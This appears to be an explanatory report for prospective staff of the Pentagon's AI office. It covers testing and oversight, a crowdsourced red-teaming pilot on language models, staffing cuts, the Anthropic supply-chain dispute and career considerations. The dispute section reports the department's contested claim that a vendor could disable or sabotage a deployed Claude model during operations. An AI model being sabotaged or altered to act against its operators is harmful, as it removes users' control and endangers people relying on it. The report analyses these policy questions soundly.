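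CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced another toolkit, this one for generative models. The toolkit takes project leaders through each stage of development and adds 33 tools to the earlier Responsible AI Toolkit. It opens with a guide to deciding whether generative AI suits the task, and a project leader who used the guide honestly might drop a bad idea early. Radha Plumb, then head of the office, presented the toolkit as a way to ensure that new capabilities "can be rapidly deployed".

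CDAO also ran a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot in military medicine with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, and announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three popular language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. They produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. An earlier exercise, in spring 2024, offered a financial bounty.

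The pilot tested the kind of specific uses that Khlaaf and Myers West ask for, and some participants were the kind of people who would use the tools. But the count of 800 vulnerabilities is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made or how serious each finding was, and CDAO announced no level at which a model would fail. CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reported that CDAO expected the results to feed into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that CDAO standardise safety thresholds in procurement and have models red-teamed before deployment.

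### What GAO found

GAO asked ten components about one AI use each. The components were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and the defence intelligence, geospatial intelligence and threat reduction agencies. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
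| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements in line with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 had none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |

The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the true number was higher, so ten cases cannot represent it, and GAO warned against generalising from them. The components also answered between June and August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy. Some projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of the gaps. Even so, the components had made more progress in setting up committees than in setting requirements those committees could enforce. In the truck example, four of the ten would have had no requirement drawn from the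 tenets, and three would not have known whether anyone was going to do the weekly check.

A specialist could usefully work on two of the complaints. The Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. An Air Force respondent said companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics, which makes independent testing harder.

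CDAO's Responsible AI Working Council, the standing forum for this work since 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including the generative AI toolkit. During those months, four components had difficulties that they thought collaboration would have eased. The Air Force, for instance, had trouble learning from other components while it built its governance structure. The council is meeting again but has no charter, and GAO thinks it could stop meeting again.

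The department authorised ten Responsible AI posts at CDAO in 2023, including one for an ethicist. In February 2026 only three were filled, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring that followed the 2025 realignment. Three people cannot closely monitor 378 uses of AI. In April, nearly four years after the Pathway was published, 29 of its 64 tasks were still incomplete.

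GAO recommended that the office give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed by email to both recommendations. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had acted on neither by 22 October.

These findings show that the work is patchy, but not whether it has ever changed a system. It is hard to find a public example of the department delaying or cancelling a system because of the office's tests. Classified examples may exist, and project leaders can fix faults after a test without leaving a public record. On the evidence available, the office has influenced how some components test, but outsiders cannot show that it has kept any system out of use.

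### What the January 2026 strategy changed

The Department of War (2026) issued Hegseth's AI strategy as a memo on 9 January. Under a heading about clarifying Responsible AI, Hegseth dismissed "Utopian Idealism" and redefined Responsible AI. He barred the department from using models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and required it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is an AI company's terms limiting what customers may do with its models, and the department's dispute with Anthropic was about such terms.

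In his memo, Hegseth gave CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for model objectivity as a main procurement criterion, and gave acquisition officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. He also told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. These orders are mostly about what a supplier may forbid, whereas the 2020 principles are about how a system behaves and who is accountable for it. Hegseth did not repeal the principles, but he gave the people responsible for them different priorities.

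Other parts of the memo affect testers more directly. Hegseth called for the removal of "blockers" in a list that includes test and evaluation. The sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing rules among the obstacles, though it could also mean obstacles to testing. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. The principles, the tenets and the Pathway all rest on department policy, so the board could apparently waive them.

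The office also has to get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release. It reports on how fast its projects deploy, and the department bases future funding mainly on how much the projects are used and how they affect missions. A tester who holds a model back for six weeks would make the office miss the 30-day target.

The department's main reason is competition. Hegseth regards military AI as a race in which delay carries the greater risk, and Michael said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported. The memo also presents speed as a way to improve quality. Frontier models are becoming "more robust every day", so waiting can leave troops with a worse model, and small teams working with operators can get feedback within days. In a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth complained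 of staffing and committee cycles "measured in months and years", according to NPR. The Working Council's long break partly supports that complaint.

The implied argument about usage policies is that the law, rather than a company's terms of service, should limit what the military does. "Any lawful use" removes the company's limits without setting the democratically chosen safety thresholds that Khlaaf and Myers West want in their place.

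Critics reply that a lawful use can still be unsafe. AI researchers and international organisations have long wanted strict rules for AI in weapons that might behave unpredictably or operate with little human control. They argue, NPR reports, that such weapons could endanger soldiers and civilians and escalate wars quickly. For example, looking for military trucks is lawful, but most alerts from the hypothetical system above would still be wrong. GAO's response to the department is that responsible development is what lets troops adopt AI "quickly and confidently".

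The department's reasoning is strongest for office software. A poor summary on GenAI.mil usually does little harm, and users can report it the same day. The reasoning is much weaker for targeting, where the first error may kill people and may go unrecognized for weeks. Hegseth set the same deadlines and approach to risk for both.

### The offices that test and approve weapons

The office's testers are separate from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff independently judge whether new weapons work as intended. Some of the testing these staff oversee is required by law, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it. In December 2024 the Director issued the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

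Five months later Hegseth ordered that office's authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the details from a separate GAO audit. Hegseth expected the cut to save $300 million a year and improve the forces' "lethality, readiness, and efficiency". Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called it "reckless and damaging".

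Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. But the number of programmes under the Director's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. In February 2026 the Director's staff were overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on one of the department's faster acquisition routes. The auditors concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, though they did not identify one that had. Someone in the AI office whose warnings are ignored can therefore rely less on the Director's later, independent check.

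Autonomous weapons have their own approval process under Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and updated in 2023 to reflect advances in AI. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Under Secretary for Policy take part in both reviews, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The head of the AI office is not an approver but now works for one, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

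### What a tester or policy analyst can stop

Few people in the office can stop a system outright, and those who can mostly work on the office's own products. A programme manager can reject a contractor's work, and the officials who authorise systems to run can withhold permission. They are more likely to do so over contract performance or cybersecurity than because a model tends to mislead its users.

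A tester has more chance of causing a delay. A programme manager may agree to rerun a test if the tester shows that the plan leaves out the conditions in which troops will use the system, or if the system fails badly enough to embarrass the programme. But if the tester is relying on department policy, a leader in a hurry can take the matter to the Barrier Removal Board at its next monthly meeting.

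The office's testers and policy analysts can usually only advise on systems that belong to the services, and their advice is most useful before the requirements are set. A specialist who persuaded the Army to set a separate error limit for the hour before sunset would do more than one who found the problem after the software had passed. A policy analyst could draft contract terms that require vendors to disclose test results and known failures, which would help with the Air Force's complaint about proprietary models. The "any lawful use" rule doesn't prevent this, because it only limits what vendors may forbid.

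## How much influence and job security staff have

Advice changes a programme only if somebody senior takes it up, and the office's senior people have changed often. It has had four permanent chiefs since 2022:

| Chief | In post | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Craig Martell | 2022 to early 2024 | Commercial technology |
| Radha Plumb | April 2024 to January 2025 | Defence acquisition |
| Douglas Matty | April to December 2025 | Army officer |
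| Cameron Stanley | 2026 to present | Project Maven, then Amazon Web Services |

Plumb and Matty each lasted less than ten months. The deputy, Margie Palmieri, gave the office some continuity by running it between permanent chiefs, but she left in August 2025 after more than three years, according to DefenseScoop's *Longtime CDAO deputy Margie Palmieri poised to depart defense AI hub*. Lower-level posts have turned over too. In September 2026, CDAO's *Leadership* page listed Colonel Molly Solsbury as director of the Maven Smart System, but an anonymous source told Vincent that by late November she no longer had the job.

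### The losses of 2025

The worst period for staff began in early 2025. Hegseth announced in February that he would cut 5 to 8 per cent of the department's roughly 760,000 civilians, and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, helped make the cuts. DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* lists the heads of mission analytics and of advanced command and control, and the acting head of acquisitions and assurance, among those who had left CDAO by that spring. The director of the Defense Digital Service and her team also left. An anonymous official called CDAO "clearly in crisis" and said people were leaving both because of the cuts and by choice. CDAO would not say how many had accepted the government's offers of paid resignation.

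CDAO then abolished its technology directorate, which had a budget of more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official told DefenseScoop that this had "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had their own technical staff (*Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'*). CDAO did not explain what had happened to the directorate's employees.

The effect on Advana, the data platform, is easier to trace. CDAO had paused development in June 2024 to strengthen the system, and it planned a ten-year, $15 billion contract to bring in more software companies. But it lost two of its top architects and many supporting staff, and by late summer 2025 the contract was on hold. In Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform*, one anonymous defence official estimated that the cuts had removed 80 per cent of contracted staff and said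 turnover was close to 60 per cent. Another person familiar with the matter attributed the contractor losses to normal changes between contracts. The delays are better supported, since several current and former officials described them. Some said that offices had begun to keep their data to themselves again.

A few departures did so much damage because the work depends on knowledge that is hard to replace. "Literally, there's no one else to do it," one official said. Connecting a single data source can take months of security checks, and staff need to know which command holds the data and what the data mean.

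The department rejected this account, telling Defense One that "claims of dysfunction are unfounded". It had earlier told DefenseScoop that many of the personnel changes were meant to match staff to the organisation's functions. Emil Michael gave a different reason for the departures. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort*, he said CDAO had some great engineers, but "because it wasn't moving to capability, a lot of the good talent left". He added that rebuilding was hard because people with advanced AI skills can earn much more in industry.

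Michael joined the department on 20 May 2025, after many of the departures, and acknowledged knowing the earlier history only from outside. His explanation may well fit engineers who were tired of prototypes that nobody used, but it doesn't fit the technology directorate, which the office closed to save money. The risk these accounts describe is that a reorganisation can remove a whole team, however good its work. None of them describes anyone losing a job for giving unwelcome safety advice.

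### A workforce the department cannot count

AI staff often can't look up the next grade and what it requires, as military doctors and lawyers can. GAO found in December 2023 that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. The department had written descriptions of AI work roles, but nobody was responsible for the remaining steps, which included marking those roles in personnel databases, creating a qualification programme and updating the guidance on managing the workforce.

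If the personnel system does not record a safety specialist's post as AI work, nobody can forecast how many such specialists the department will need, and a manager defending the post against cuts has less evidence to cite. Testers also have no recognised qualification that they could take from this office to the Navy.

GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility for the remaining steps, set a timeline for them, and align its personnel plan with its strategy. When GAO last updated the status of these recommendations, in September 2025, the first two were open and the third was partly addressed. The department had promised to mark the AI roles by September 2026 and to finish by March 2027, but it also said it needed more money.

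### The dispute with Anthropic

The department's dispute with Anthropic is the best public evidence of who sets limits on the military use of AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which both sides accept. In July 2025 CDAO awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. Anthropic's terms for military users of its Claude models already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of stopping uses that broke these terms.

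That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that the law on surveillance did not anticipate what AI could do with Americans' data.

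Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, while Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

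Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo, which said that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, had become hostile in the press, and wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said the last claim came from a December 2025 meeting where Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander could reasonably object to depending on such a call.

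Anthropic replied that once the department has installed a Claude model, the model does not change and the company cannot access it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before they approve it. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic's lawyer told appeal judges that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it.

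Hegseth had made the designation under two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. By then the department had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that it might sabotage a future version of Claude. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which Lin found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

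Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. On 3 September, Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

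The department won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. The majority thought it was the Secretary's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology, according to the summary of the opinion in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

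On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

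### What part the office's staff played

CDAO awarded the original agreement, but its superiors handled the dispute. Michael conducted the negotiations and wrote the memo. The department's Chief Information Officer and its under secretary for acquisition recommended the designation, and Hegseth made it. The Chief Information Officer ordered components to remove Claude within 180 days. It is not publicly known whether anyone asked CDAO's staff for advice, or what they advised.

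The way the department made its case suggests that technical advice had little influence. The department's testers should have been able to advise on whether a sabotaged update would get through, but Lin found no discussion of this in the record the department compiled to justify its decision. The department prepared nearly all of that record after Hegseth had announced the outcome.

Anthropic had a product that Hegseth admired and the money to sue, but it still could not keep two limits in its contract. An analyst in the office has far less leverage over such questions. Staff may have more influence on narrower matters that never reach the Secretary, such as how a contract defines an adequate test. Anthropic and the department exchanged draft terms for three months, and the emails stayed respectful until the argument became public. If Lin is right about the motive, the department tolerated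 Anthropic's disagreement while it was private and punished the company for voicing it publicly. One dispute with a company can't establish how managers treat their own staff, but a recruit would be wise to assume that they also tolerate disagreement only in private.

Recruits who came to AI safety through effective altruism have a further reason for caution. When Hegseth, the department's head, announced the designation, he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", though the recruits' own managers may not share his view of the movement.

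### The difference one person makes

A common argument about careers is that an employee's effect is the difference between what happens if they take the job and what would probably happen if they didn't. Let *v* be the value of the employee's work, *r* the value of the likely replacement's work, and *p* the chance that the office would fill the post without them. The effect is then *v* − *p* × *r*. To decide whether to apply, a person would also subtract the good they could do in another job.

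Suppose a safety-minded engineer competing for a post on the War Data Platform would catch five serious data errors a year, such as an outdated record of a building's use, and the next candidate would catch four. The office will certainly fill the post, so *p* is 1 and the engineer's effect is one extra error caught a year. The same reasoning applies to harm, since someone who declines a targeting job on Agent Network delays the project by roughly the time it takes to hire someone else.

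Advana shows that *p* can be less than 1, since CDAO could not readily replace the architects it lost in 2025. If *p* were 0.5 for our engineer, the effect would be 5 − 0.5 × 4, or three errors a year. A person may therefore do more good by staying through a round of cuts than by joining in a normal year. Michael's complaint about recruitment suggests that people with rare skills also have a larger effect, because the next candidate may know much less about how models fail.

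The formula does not show whether it is right to do the work. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job. By the replacement argument George should accept, but Williams thought this argument left out George's special responsibility for his own actions. Someone who agrees with Williams can refuse to work on targeting even if refusing saves nobody.

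By contrast, nobody is doing the work of the seven vacant Responsible AI posts, so *p* is 0 and a new specialist's whole output would count, but the posts aren't open to applicants. Suppose a specialist in one of them would prevent ten serious errors a year. If there is a one in ten chance that the office opens a post next year, and an applicant would then have a one in five chance of getting it, the expected effect is 10 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2 errors prevented a year. On these invented figures, taking the engineering job has five times the expected effect of waiting for a Responsible AI post.

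The best prospects are probably between the two, in open posts where few applicants know about AI safety. The Generative AI Program Manager job was one such post. Taking an open job can also position someone to move to a Responsible AI post if one reopens.

### What the job leads to

David Jin's career shows that a tester can rise within the office. He led CDAO's AI assessment and assurance division and developed its approach to evaluating language models. He then ran the rollout of GenAI.mil, and by September 2026 he was acting deputy chief for the department's internal business. He gained seniority by moving from testing to deployment. That may be good for deployment, but the testing side lost an experienced leader.

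Others have moved between government, industry and research. Bill Streilein, the first chief technology officer, returned to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as Diane Staheli did later. Matty went to Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence project. Stanley, who led Project Maven in 2021 and 2022, came back from industry to run the office. Two of the deputy chiefs in September 2026 had worked for Palantir, which built Maven. These are senior people, so their careers are a poor guide to what a junior analyst can expect after two years.

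A security clearance helps with many of these moves. It lapses when the holder leaves cleared work, but a new employer can usually restore it within about two years of that departure without starting the process again. AI companies that sell to the military need cleared staff, and approval is slow. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance as a company took 18 months. A clearance helps little at a university or an advocacy group. While it is active, the holder must also report foreign travel and close foreign contacts, which can be awkward in a field as international as AI safety.

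Limits on publishing continue after staff leave. Staff with security clearances sign a lifelong agreement not to disclose classified information, and former staff must submit any writing that might contain it for review before publication. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take what Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had earned from a book he published without review. A researcher who spends three years testing models on classified networks may leave with almost no work they can show a future employer.

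Current staff also have less freedom to speak than Anthropic had. Lin noted that the government may restrict its employees' speech in ways that would be unconstitutional if applied to the public. Under *Garcetti v. Ceballos*, a 2006 Supreme Court decision, the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their duties. If a manager punished a tester for an internal warning, the tester would have to rely on whistleblower law, which protects certain reports of wrongdoing to inspectors general and Congress. That law offers much less help when the tester and manager simply disagree about whether a model is ready.

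Federal law lets former staff work in industry, with some restrictions. They may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract they worked on personally and substantially. For two years after leaving, they also may not do so on contracts that were under their responsibility in their last year. The most senior officials face further limits on lobbying.

The rules are stricter for people who buy technology. Under the Procurement Integrity Act, a programme manager on a contract worth more than $10 million generally cannot accept pay from that contractor for a year afterwards. Staff must also withdraw from decisions that affect a company while they discuss a job with it. Anyone who hopes to move from the office to a frontier AI company may want to ask an ethics official which contracts would restrict that move before agreeing to manage one.
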